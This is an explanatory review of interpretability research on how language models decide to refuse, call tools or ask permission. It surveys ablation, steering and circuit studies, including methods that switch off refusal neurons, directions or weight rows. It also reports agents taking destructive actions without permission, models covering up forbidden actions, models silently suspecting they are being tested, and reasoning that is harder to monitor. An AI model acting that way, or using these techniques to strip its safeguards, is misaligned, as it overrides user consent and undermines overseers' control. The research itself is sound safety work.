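A model may describe the problem with an action and still go ahead. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer, using tasks in which a fact about a person makes an ordinary action harmful. In 98.8 per cent of harmful runs without written reasoning, the agents never mentioned the fact. With reasoning, they often described the conflict and still confirmed the action. Asking them first whether the action was safe reduced harmful confirmations by only 5.3 percentage points without reasoning and 11.5 points with it. These results cover only the agents' behaviour, but they suggest that a component that recognises harm, if researchers found one, would not necessarily control the action.

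### Asking a person first

Asking for consent is a separate decision because many actions are not harmful in themselves but are unsafe to take without permission. Deleting a folder may be what the user wants or a serious mistake, depending on what they have agreed to. To handle this well, a model has to represent who authorised what, much as it would have to represent the terms on which Maria confided in Tom.

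The closest evidence about mechanism comes from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on its safety tests of that model. The researchers collected real coding sessions in which an earlier version of the model had taken a hard-to-reverse action without adequate permission, such as deleting files or changing a live database. They cut off each session just before that action, let the model continue many times, and steered it along different directions.

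Steering the model along directions for calm emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed", made it less likely to stop and think and more likely to take a destructive action. Directions for frustration, paranoia and traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" had the opposite effect. Without steering, directions for positive emotions were also more active in the steps before a destructive action than in the steps before the model paused to think, while directions for negative emotions and careful traits were less active.

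These results link a few internal directions to unauthorised actions, but Anthropic measured how often the model deliberated and made destructive calls, and did not report how often it asked the user. A model that thinks for longer could ask for permission, but it could also pick a safer command or give up on the task. In one session where the model was searching for login details, weakening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" led it to carry on by ordinary means, while strengthening the feature often led it to refuse. Both changes reduced the unwanted searches, but neither carrying on by ordinary means nor refusing is the same as asking for consent.

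*Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) used activations to detect instructions that an agent couldn't carry out, then steered the agent towards ending the task. This is also different from asking whether to start a task that the agent can carry out.

The tool-call vector can't isolate requests for consent, because Gong and colleagues divided replies only into tool calls and everything else. A refusal, a direct answer and the question "Shall I delete these files?" all begin with ordinary text, so they would all count as choosing not to call a tool, and subtracting the vector might produce any of them. If a product gives the model a tool for asking the user questions, a request for consent would count as a tool call, and adding the vector might make it more likely.

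The work on harmful requests has a similar limitation. When tools were available, Rodríguez and colleagues checked for calls to the harmful function, which wouldn't distinguish a model that paused to ask permission from one that refused. Their harmful tasks are also poorly suited to studying consent, since the user has already asked for the action and permission doesn't make it acceptable. Probes for tool need don't measure whether the user has approved a call, because sending an email requires the email tool whether or not Tom has approved the message.

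*SteerBench-Work* (2026) separates the possible responses by having models choose, in 15,900 trials, whether an agent should continue, show its progress, ask for clarification, request approval or pass the matter on. But the benchmark scores only the models' answers and doesn't look for components. Its instructions also explain which actions are risky enough to need a person, so it partly measures how well a model applies a given policy.

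To find these components, researchers could start with pairs of sessions that differ only in whether the user has given permission. Patching activations from one session into the other would show which ones change a call into a request for approval. Researchers would also need pairs that differ in harm but not in permission, to check that they hadn't just found the components behind refusal.

### Approval in the surrounding software

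In current coding agents, people often approve tool calls through software outside the model. For example, Claude Code's permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", according to Anthropic's documentation. A confirmation box triggered by such a rule is therefore not evidence that the model was uncertain about the call.

OpenAI divides the job similarly in Codex, its coding agent. According to OpenAI's documentation, a sandbox limits what the agent can technically do, such as where it can write files and whether it can use the network. A separate approval policy determines when the agent must ask the user, for example before it leaves the sandbox. In Auto-review mode, a second Codex agent judges these requests in place of the user. OpenAI says it separated the reviewer from the main agent because the main agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat an approval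 boundary as another obstacle.

Such software can also let an action through because the user approved something earlier. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examined how several production agents store approvals, then repeated approved actions with one detail changed at a time. The agents' software varied in how much it recorded of what the user had seen when approving. If a program stores only a command's name, for instance, a command approved for one folder might later run on another without a new prompt. The stored approval would explain the missing prompt without any change inside the model.

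Codex's arrangement still leaves the model one decision, which is whether to request permission to act outside the sandbox or look for another way to do the task when it reaches the sandbox's limits. The request is an observable output, so researchers with white-box access could search for the components behind it with the methods Gong and colleagues used for tool calls. They would have to vary the user's permission while keeping the sandbox rules the same, because otherwise they might find only the components that detect a blocked command.

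## If changing a component changes the behaviour, has the behaviour been located?

Changing a behaviour by changing a component does not by itself show that the behaviour is located there. The change may alter how a model words a refusal without altering whether it helps, or it may replace one wrong decision with another. An ablation can also have no effect even though the component matters, because another component takes over. Even when an edit works as intended, edits to different components may work just as well.

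### Fifty neurons that change the wording

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, found 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B that pass almost every standard test for a refusal mechanism. The researchers, who work at the security company Palo Alto Networks, measured refusal by the scores of possible first tokens:

gap = (average score of refusal openings) − (average score of helpful openings)

A refusal might open with "Sorry" and a helpful answer with "Sure". They ran the model on harmful prompts and on slightly altered copies in which it recognised the harmful words less reliably. They then scored each neuron:

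importance = (effect of one unit of activation on the gap) × (change in activation between the two versions)

If each unit of a neuron's activation adds 0.5 to the gap, and the activation falls by 4 in the altered copy, the neuron's importance is −2. Neurons were ranked by the absolute value of their importance. The top 50 of the 350,208 neurons were all in the last fifth of the network.

Switching off these 50 neurons reduced the gap by 64 per cent on the 16 prompts that Liu and colleagues had used to find them and by 57 per cent on 200 new ones. Switching off 50 random neurons in the same layers changed the gap by 0.2 per cent. When the researchers copied the identified neurons' activations from harmful prompts into the model's runs on six harmless ones, it refused all six. By the usual standards, these neurons are necessary and sufficient.

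Liu and colleagues report that turning off the neurons changed the form of the reply on 80 per cent of 520 harmful prompts, but the model complied with only three, and it added disclaimers even to those. On 296 prompts, it replaced its standard refusal with a warning that the request was illegal or unethical. Another 96 replies were hedged and hard to classify. (These three groups make up 76 per cent of the prompts, slightly less than the reported 80 per cent.) The warnings continued even with 500 neurons off. The 50 neurons therefore seem to control how the model words a refusal, while something else controls whether it refuses.

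This conclusion depends on how one scores the replies. In a smaller test in the same study, the researchers ablated the top 50 neurons and counted 12 of 14 refusals as having switched to compliance. But they generated only 60 tokens per reply, and probably counted a reply that opened with a warning as compliance. Someone who saw only this figure might conclude that 50 neurons hold most of the model's safety.

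The choice of opening words also affects which neurons the search finds. When Liu and colleagues used an entirely different refusal token, only 30 per cent of the neurons were the same. They find this unsurprising, since a different token defines a different behaviour. That is reasonable, but the result suggests that the search finds the neurons that produce particular words.

A high importance score is weak evidence on its own that a neuron affects a behaviour. Liu and colleagues ran the same search on seven other behaviours in Qwen3-4B and listed 50 neurons for each. For six of the seven behaviours, including tool use, switching off the listed neurons had no effect.

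Neurons with a large effect on a behaviour can still get a misleading label. In one test, the user questioned Qwen3.5-2B's correct answers to 30 factual questions, and the model gave way on 36.7 per cent of them. After the researchers ablated 20 neurons, it never gave way. Calling these "sycophancy neurons" would be misleading, because ablating ten neurons of this kind also stopped the model from correcting false claims in users' questions, which it had done 51.5 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues think the neurons make the model reconsider whenever someone states a falsehood. This helps when the falsehood is in the original question but does harm when it contradicts the model's correct answer.

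Researchers can avoid most of these mistakes by classifying full replies and testing related behaviours before they name a component. The first token is not enough to classify a reply. When the edited model in this study was asked to confirm that London was the capital of France, it began by agreeing, then explained that London was the capital of the United Kingdom and Paris was the capital of France.

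### When a corrected tool call is still wrong

An intervention can stop a mistake without producing the right decision. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) studied models that must choose between calling a tool, asking for clarification, answering directly and declining. If an intervention stops a model from choosing one wrong option, the model can still choose either of the other two wrong ones.

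In 87 of the test cases, Qwen3-8B called a tool when it should have said that it couldn't answer. Li and Li had trained a classifier to recognise this kind of error from the model's activations, and they steered the model only when the classifier detected one. Steering moved 52 of the 87 decisions away from the tool call. Of these, 38 reached the right option and 14 moved to another wrong one. The researchers summarise such results in two ways:

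target hit rate = 38 / 52 = 0.73

target gain = (38 − 14) / 87 = 0.28

The hit rate covers only the decisions that changed, while the net gain in correct decisions also reflects the 35 that didn't. A baseline that used the model's output scores instead of its activations had almost the same net gain, but its hit rate was only 0.64. Comparing only the net gains would have made the two methods look equally good.

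A net gain can also include damage to decisions that were already right. In Phi-3.5-mini, steering increased the number of correct decisions by 55, out of 548 in the test set. But the classifier had fired on 93 decisions that were already correct, and steering made 52 of them wrong, so it must have corrected 107 others. This looks more like a general push towards certain options, which helps when those options happen to be right, than the repair of a faulty component. Random vectors also produced a net gain of 14 in this model, about a quarter of the effect.

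Li and Li ran a stricter test on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2 9B, with every setting fixed in advance. In all three models, none of 59 random vectors of the same size matched the real vector's target gain. If the real vector were no better than a random one, the chance of this would be 1 in 60 for each model, so the direction matters. But in Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2 9B, the hit rates of 0.58 and 0.63 came from only 64 and 27 changed decisions, and Li and Li considered both results too uncertain to call repairs.

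Their standard for repair is fairly lenient about damage because it limits spoiled decisions as a share of all correct decisions, including those the classifier never touched. In Phi-3.5-mini, the repair spoiled 56 per cent of the correct decisions that the classifier did touch, and no model they tested met a strict limit on this second measure. They also found that the layers where a classifier detected errors well were often poor places to correct them.

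### Backup components

Ablation can also make a component look irrelevant when it isn't. In Tan's largely negative search for a refusal circuit, ablating any single block had almost no effect. A model with two routes to the same refusal could produce this result.

Suppose a model refuses whenever the signal along its refusal direction is above 3. Head A adds 4 to the signal. Head B, in a later layer, makes up any shortfall:

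output of B = max(0, 4 − signal so far)

| Heads ablated | Output of A | Output of B | Total | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 4 | Refuses |
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 | Refuses |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 | Refuses |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | Answers |

A researcher who ablated one head at a time would conclude that neither mattered. B is especially hard to find because its output is zero in every ordinary run. It contributes nothing to the refusal direction, and a gradient estimate of the effect of ablating it is also zero.

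Ablating heads in pairs would reveal both, but a model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs. A test that needs fewer runs is to ablate A while holding B at its usual output of zero. The total then falls to zero and the model answers, which shows that A normally causes the refusal. This test would still miss B, because it prevents B from responding.

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B whose removal stopped the models from refusing harmful prompts. They found 110 in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma, but 77 of the Llama features and 1,656 of the Gemma features were inactive on the prompts for which they were supposed to matter.

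When the ablation left out the inactive features, it worked on far fewer of the 861 prompts, falling from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. Setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing, so these features must have become active once the others were gone. Prakash and colleagues identify this as the "hydra effect" that McGrath and colleagues described in 2023, in which other components compensate when researchers remove one.

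The experiment is good evidence that the features switch on after an ablation, but not that they serve as a backup for refusal. Ablation can push activations into states that ordinary text never produces, and some features may just be responding to those states. Most of the features that Prakash and colleagues found seem to relate to programming or punctuation rather than harm. Better evidence would come from ordinary harmful prompts on which the main features are weak without ablation. If the backup features were active on those prompts and the model still refused, they would probably be part of how it normally refuses.

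The size of an ablation's effect is hard to interpret because a small effect may mean either that the component does little or that backup components replaced it. The same problem arises with memorised facts, since Shone and Dunlap found that models recall them through several paths.

### Editing without locating

One would expect the best place to change a fact in a model to be where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, could already complete correctly.

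The researchers used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to locate a fact. In one example, the intact model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle. Adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. Restoring the original activations in a few neighbouring layers can recover some of the lost probability, and the tracing effect is the share recovered.

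They then edited the model with ROME, which changes one feed-forward matrix to make the model give a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by how much it raised that answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

Edits were no more successful in layers where tracing had located the fact. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) in layer 6, where users of ROME normally edit GPT-J, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

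These percentages are less surprising given that ROME's average score was 99 per cent in layer 6 and above 96 per cent in every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the influence of the choice of layer probably comes from the failures in the last one. Because edits succeeded in almost every layer, there is reason not to treat a successful edit as proof of location. Hase and colleagues also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing predicted success for only one kind, which they had designed to resemble tracing. Even for that kind, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

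One reply is that causal tracing finds activations that carry a fact to the output, whereas ROME changes weights. To override a fact, an edit only has to add a strong enough signal somewhere along the route, even if the fact is stored elsewhere. Location may matter more for erasing a fact. In the *LACUNA* experiments with planted personal data, the removal method that was given the true location left the least behind for some kinds of detail.

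The components whose ablation changes a behaviour may not be the ones where the model learned it. Liu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after it learned to follow instructions. Every weight change above their detection threshold was in the attention heads, and none was in the 50 neurons that their method identified. Training seems to have sent signals through existing neurons.

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, found that the choice of weights can matter a great deal. They tried to make models refuse more often by setting rows of weights to zero. A row is the set of weights that produces one number in a component's output. They used attribution methods to find rows that promoted compliance with harmful requests more than with harmless ones, and avoided rows that seemed important for ordinary text. As a control, they removed the same number of random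 rows from each layer. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B then refused harmful requests:

| Subject | Selected rows removed | Random rows removed |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 93% | 26% |
| Adult content | 50% | 4% |
| Medical | 77% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 56% | 0.5% |

The random rows came from the same layers, so the choice of layers can't explain the difference. However, the random control probably exaggerates the difference. The unmodified model refused about 49 per cent of the hate requests, so removing random rows made it refuse less. For the medical and legal requests, Eswar and colleagues had to remove 10 per cent of the rows, which destroyed much of the model's general ability and may have left it unable to write a refusal.

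The results for hate and crime are cleaner, because the researchers removed only 2 per cent of the rows. The edited models refused at most 8 per cent of the matched harmless requests. But on a harder set of harmless requests, which resemble harmful ones, refusals rose from 30 per cent to between 57 and 88 per cent, so some of the added refusals reflect a more general tendency to refuse. The edited models' accuracy on a school mathematics test also fell by 22 to 34 percentage points.

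The two main attribution methods selected very different rows. Of all the rows selected by at least one method, only 3 to 6 per cent were selected by both, so two lists of 100 rows would share about 6 to 11. Yet removing either set made the models refuse more. Eswar and colleagues therefore claim that the selected rows are sufficient and random ones are not, but they do not claim that any particular set is necessary or unique. The removed rows had also favoured compliance, so at most the researchers located something that normally suppresses refusal.

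The paper also warns that a method can give consistent results and still choose the wrong rows. One method ranked rows by their average activation, and its ranking from 8 samples of text was almost the same as its ranking from 128 (a correlation of 0.994). But removing the rows it chose reduced refusals of hate requests from 49 to 12 per cent, the opposite of the intended effect.

Shone and Dunlap found a different problem in the second part of *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability*. Most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. They examined public models that other researchers had trained with these methods, and compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model. The finding agrees with the studies of personal data, in which a little further training often brought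 back details that a model had supposedly forgotten.

Shone and Dunlap compare the more general unlearning methods to a backdoor, a learned response that certain inputs trigger. The model may recognise a hazardous subject and then disrupt its own answer. If so, the components that changed during unlearning would show where the model suppresses the knowledge, which could itself be stored elsewhere. A test score can't distinguish suppressed knowledge from removed knowledge, because it falls in both cases.

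### When several circuits fit

A circuit that reproduces a behaviour perfectly with the rest of the network removed may not be the only one that can. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) investigates this in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

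There are several ways for a network to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it could check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", then combine the results. To understand how the network works, researchers need to find out which method it uses and which neurons carry out each step.

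Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each computed the function perfectly. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to label the neurons as logical steps consistent with their activations, for a total of more than 45,000 interpretations. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't produce a single explanation either. They tried two algorithms and found 159 places where one or the other matched the network perfectly, including under interventions.

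The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, and none of the networks had exactly one interpretation.

These figures overstate the disagreement in one way, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count as separate. The networks are also very different from language models. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell as functions were added, up to about four. A language model must do a vast number of things with the same weights, which might rule out many alternatives. But it is also far larger, and larger networks had more explanations. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They accept that language models may be different,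 but argue that someone would have to show why.

The best reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation need only predict a behaviour or let people control it. This seems right for a monitor. If activity in a certain circuit reliably precedes harmful tool calls, a developer can use it as a warning even if another circuit would work equally well. This reply is a weaker defence of the claim that a model's safety depends on one named circuit, because an attack or further training might disable that circuit and leave the alternatives working, or the reverse.

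Méloux and colleagues point out that one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation, so researchers can't decide between two circuits just by picking the smaller one. They need an input or an intervention for which the circuits predict different results. For refusal, they could look for requests where one circuit predicts a refusal and the other an answer.

Researchers also need to check that their method wouldn't find a circuit where none exists. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can likewise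 produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives. For a refusal circuit, one simple check would be to repeat the search after randomly relabelling the prompts as harmful or harmless.

### What partial accounts still offer

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to explain models completely by describing their components and how these interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months, and wrote that a complete explanation had proved difficult. Nanda, Engels and colleagues had reported a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Their team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly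 on practical problems and measure progress by experiment.

Lindsey also gives more urgent reasons. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and Anthropic wants to know why. Claude also isn't the only model whose written reasoning has become a poorer guide. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

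A partial account can help with this work even if it doesn't identify a unique mechanism. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a method that trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. In a separate test, AI agents with these descriptions were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents without them.

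The descriptions can still be wrong, because training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require them to be true or easy to understand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

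Cammarata thinks most neurons are already readable and is more optimistic about explaining models in full. He wants researchers to study neurons and circuits directly, using many AI agents to run the experiments. If he is right, proposing a circuit for refusal will become much easier. Researchers would still have to test it against alternatives, because several readable circuits in a network can produce the same reply.

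## Does a map survive a change of language, answer format or training?

Researchers usually make a map using one set of English prompts and one version of a model, but people then use the model in other languages and answer formats, and train it further. Directions in the residual stream have often carried over to these settings, more reliably than lists of particular heads, neurons or other units.

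### A fair test of transfer

A fair test keeps the old map fixed. The researcher ablates its components in the new setting, then separately ablates components found by a fresh search there and matched random components. Suppose refusals fall by 30 percentage points with the old components, 40 with the fresh ones and 10 with the random ones. After subtracting the random effect, the old map has (30 − 10) / (40 − 10), or two-thirds, of the fresh map's effect. The refusal rate before ablation also matters, because it limits how far refusals can fall.

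Researchers can also draw a second map and count how many components the two share:

overlap = (components in both maps) / (components in at least one map)

Two circuits of 100 neurons that share 41 have an overlap of 41/159, or 0.26. Running the same search twice on an unchanged model might give a similar figure, so a low overlap is hard to interpret as a change in the circuit without repeated searches in the original setting.

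### Other languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages. Removing a refusal direction calculated from English alone made models from four families answer many more harmful requests in every language. Removing directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well. Adding the English direction reduced harmful answers. In Gemma 2 9B, they fell to zero in most languages and from 58 to 28 per cent in Yoruba.

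The models still refused much less often in some languages than in others. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because activations for harmful and harmless requests are less clearly separated outside English. They measured separation with a score that is 1 for completely distinct groups and about 0 for overlapping ones. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B without any intervention:

| Language | Harmful requests answered | Separation score |
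|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 |

English has the clearest separation and the fewest harmful answers, but the other languages don't follow this pattern. Yoruba has a higher separation score than German but far more harmful answers, so weak separation can't fully explain the harmful answers.

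In Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and Indian languages, the problem seems to arise later in the network. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* compared English with five Indian languages, using 100 harmful requests and a harmless counterpart to each. In layer 11, the harm directions for English and the Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.90. Adding the harm direction at every step of the reply turned 65 per cent of harmful answers in the Indian languages into refusals, compared with about 13 per cent for random directions of the same length.

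The components near the output had much less in common across languages. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, and most of its layers send each token to 6 of 128 small MLPs, called experts. For each language, the researchers listed the ten experts in each layer whose use correlated most strongly with harm. The English list shared five to seven experts with each Indian-language list in layer 11, but at most two in the last layer, where the average overlap was no higher than chance. Qwen3-30B-A3B showed the same pattern.

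A list of late-layer experts identified from English prompts would probably miss most of the relevant experts in Tamil. Similarly, when privacy neurons were identified in English, editing them protected data less well in other languages. The correlation doesn't show that these experts produce the refusal.

### Answering with a single letter

Tests of dangerous knowledge often ask a model to choose A, B, C or D. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked 3,668 such questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, both with and without the options. Without the options, Llama 3.1 8B declined in about 10 per cent of its replies and Qwen3 8B in about 1 per cent. When told to answer with a letter, both models almost always did, even for questions that Llama usually declined in open-ended form.

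The instruction to reply with a letter seems to matter more than listing the options. Llama usually declined a set of 154 questions when they were asked in open-ended form. When the prompt listed options without this instruction, the probability that Llama's reply would begin with "I", as its refusals do, was about 0.5. Adding the instruction lowered it to about 0.05.

Part of this drop is unavoidable, since a reply that begins with "B" can't also begin with "I". The activations are better evidence. In layer 11 of Llama, activations for questions the model usually declined had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction when the questions were open-ended, but less than 0.04 when they were multiple-choice. Harmless questions scored about 0.03. The difference was much smaller in Qwen.

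Epifantsev and colleagues then ablated the ten heads in Llama that contributed most to the scores of the answer letters. The probability of "I" rose from about 0.008 to 0.05, while ablating random heads from the same layers changed little. These heads seem to compete with refusal, but removing them restored only a small part of it. Refusal did not return in Qwen, or when the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) demanded a letter.

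A high score on a multiple-choice test is evidence that a model has dangerous knowledge, but neither a high nor a low score shows whether the model would share that knowledge or refuse when asked an open question. Evaluators who want to measure refusal should ask the open-ended versions too.

### Reasoning before the answer

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens between the request and its reply, so activations at the end of the prompt may not determine that reply. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a probe to distinguish refusals from ordinary replies and applied it to every token of the reasoning. In several models that often answer harmful requests, including two trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, the predicted chance of refusal rose and stayed high, then fell sharply at the last few tokens, where fixed text closes the reasoning.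 Models that refuse more reliably, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no such "refusal cliff".

To find the source of the drop, Yin and colleagues fed each attention head's output at that position into the probe separately. A few heads pushed strongly against refusal. Switching off the top 3 per cent of heads brought the share of harmful replies below 10 per cent. They also fine-tuned two models on the 700 training examples with the largest drops, out of about 40,000. Harmful replies to direct requests fell from about 32 per cent to 5 per cent in one model and 3 per cent in the other, nearly as low as after training on the full set.

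Yin and colleagues conclude that the models intend to refuse until these heads suppress the intention. But the probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and replies to ordinary conversations, so it may partly detect harmful subject matter. A high score during the reasoning could mean only that the model is writing about something harmful. The drop in score might mark the point where the activations begin to reflect the upcoming reply, like the change that Zhao and colleagues found between the end of a request and the end of the prompt.

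Some models can either reason first or answer directly, so the two modes can be compared using the same weights. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *When Thinking Backfires* that switching reasoning on increased the rate of harmful replies in all four Qwen3 models they tested, for example from 7.6 to 23.1 per cent in the 32B model. In Qwen3 4B with reasoning off, they identified attention heads that attend to the empty space where the reasoning would go. Ablating these heads weakened the refusal signal more than ablating random ones. With reasoning on, one of these heads attended to an earlier token instead. We therefore can't assume that a head plays the same role in both modes.

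### Further training

Models refuse some harmful requests even before safety training. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the MLP neurons responsible in base versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. These models refused 48, 35 and 16 per cent of one set of harmful requests, respectively. The researchers trained a mask to find a small set of neurons that would produce refusals on their own and whose removal would make the rest of the model comply.

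The resulting circuits contained less than 1 per cent of the neurons. Each model refused every request in the set when all other MLP neurons were off, and none when only the circuit was off. On a second test, removing the circuit raised the share of harmful answers from 33–48 per cent to about 90 per cent, much more than removing the same number of random neurons did. This is good evidence that the circuits affect refusal. The isolated circuits' perfect score is weaker evidence, because a damaged network that refused everything would get it too. Testing them on harmless requests would help rule this out.

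Yu and colleagues then gave Llama safety training and repeated the search at successive checkpoints (saved versions of the model), starting each search from the previous circuit. The overlap between circuits from neighbouring checkpoints fell from 0.98 to 0.78, and the later circuits had an overlap of about 0.60 with the base model's. Searches started independently at the same checkpoint had an overlap of only 0.26, so the search can find quite different circuits in an unchanged model, and starting from the previous circuit keeps the results artificially similar. Repeating the search from the same starting circuit on one unchanged checkpoint would show how much of the change in circuits comes from training.

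The old circuit can still be useful for choosing which neurons to train. When Yu and colleagues confined safety training to the circuit found in Llama before that training, the model gave harmful answers to 5.5 per cent of test requests, compared with 20.3 per cent when they trained the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The advantage was smaller in Qwen and Mistral.

The training method may also change which kinds of component matter for refusal. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained base versions of three models in three ways: imitating good replies, imitating replies that include reasoning about safety, and learning to prefer good replies to bad ones. They used activation patching to measure each component's effect on refusal. A negative number means the component reduces refusal.

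In Llama 3.1 8B, an attention head in layer 30 had the largest effect after training by plain imitation (−0.33). After training with reasoning, the MLP in layer 31 had the largest effect (+0.90), and after preference training the effect was spread over several MLPs. Qwen3 8B relied mainly on MLPs whatever the training method. In Gemma 2 9B, many components had similar effects after plain imitation and preference training, but after training with reasoning a few MLPs had much larger effects than the attention heads.

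It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the training method, because preference training used different prompts from the other two methods and the methods produced models that refused at very different rates. Some of the rankings were also unstable. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, the rankings for Gemma had a correlation of 0.93 after training with reasoning, but only 0.45 after plain imitation and 0.39 after preference training. Repeating each training method with several random seeds would show whether results differ more between methods than between runs of the same method.

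A direction found before further training doesn't always work afterwards either. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that a refusal direction from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B made a fine-tuned version refuse 85 per cent of inputs, but transferred poorly to the official chat version. The order of training can also matter. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that teaching models to refuse harmful requests before teaching them to decline questions they couldn't answer damaged their general abilities, while the reverse order preserved those abilities.

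Training on subjects unrelated to safety can also affect refusal. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on school mathematics problems with worked solutions, and harmful replies rose by an average of 5 percentage points. Training on similar text that only required copying caused almost no change. Switching off the neurons they had linked to refusal increased harmful replies by 13 points and lowered mathematics scores by 18 points, while switching off random neurons lowered mathematics scores by 7 points. Some neurons therefore seem to be involved in both refusal and mathematics, which could explain why mathematics training disturbs refusal.

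### Models with experts

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router gives each expert a weight *p* for the current token, and only the experts with the largest weights run:

output = *p*₁E₁(*x*) + *p*₂E₂(*x*) + … (selected experts only)

An expert's effect depends both on what it computes and on how often the router selects it. An expert that strongly promotes refusal but runs on only one in ten harmful requests will look unimportant on average. If a researcher blocks it, the router may select another expert in its place, so the experiment changes more than the component being tested.

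Researchers can look for "safety experts" by counting which experts the router selects more often for harmful requests. These counts vary with the prompts, so *SAFEx* (2025) repeats the selection on many samples and keeps the experts that recur. But Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found that routing counts did not reliably predict which experts gave effective steering directions.

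Marbut and colleagues calculated a refusal direction from each expert's output in GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE. On average, a single expert's direction had 78 per cent of the effect of a whole-layer direction when applied at its own best location, but only 54 per cent when applied at the whole-layer direction's location. To get these directions, they forced every expert to process every token, including tokens the router would have sent to other experts. The results therefore show what an expert could contribute, which may differ from what it normally contributes.

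The surrounding prompt also affects the results. With the location fixed, directions from experts had 76 per cent of the whole-layer effect without a system prompt, but 46 per cent when a system prompt told the model to be safe. COAI Research's *How Models Say No* (2026) found that steering GPT-OSS 20B was much less effective when requests had the standard chat formatting used in deployment. A map made without that formatting could overstate how much control a direction gives in practice.

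### When to draw a new map

Researchers always need a new map for a different architecture, because attention head 25 in one model has no counterpart in another. They probably also need one after a new training method or a major round of further training. After a smaller update, even one unrelated to safety, they can test the old map before deciding whether to make a new one.

If the weights are unchanged, it makes sense for the researcher to run the same test after a change of language, required answer format or system prompt, or after giving the model tools or switching it to reasoning. The test needs only the old components, some matched random ones and a varied set of new prompts. If the old components have little more effect than the random ones, the researcher needs a new map. Otherwise, the old map can stay in use.

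## What would an outsider need to repeat a published result?

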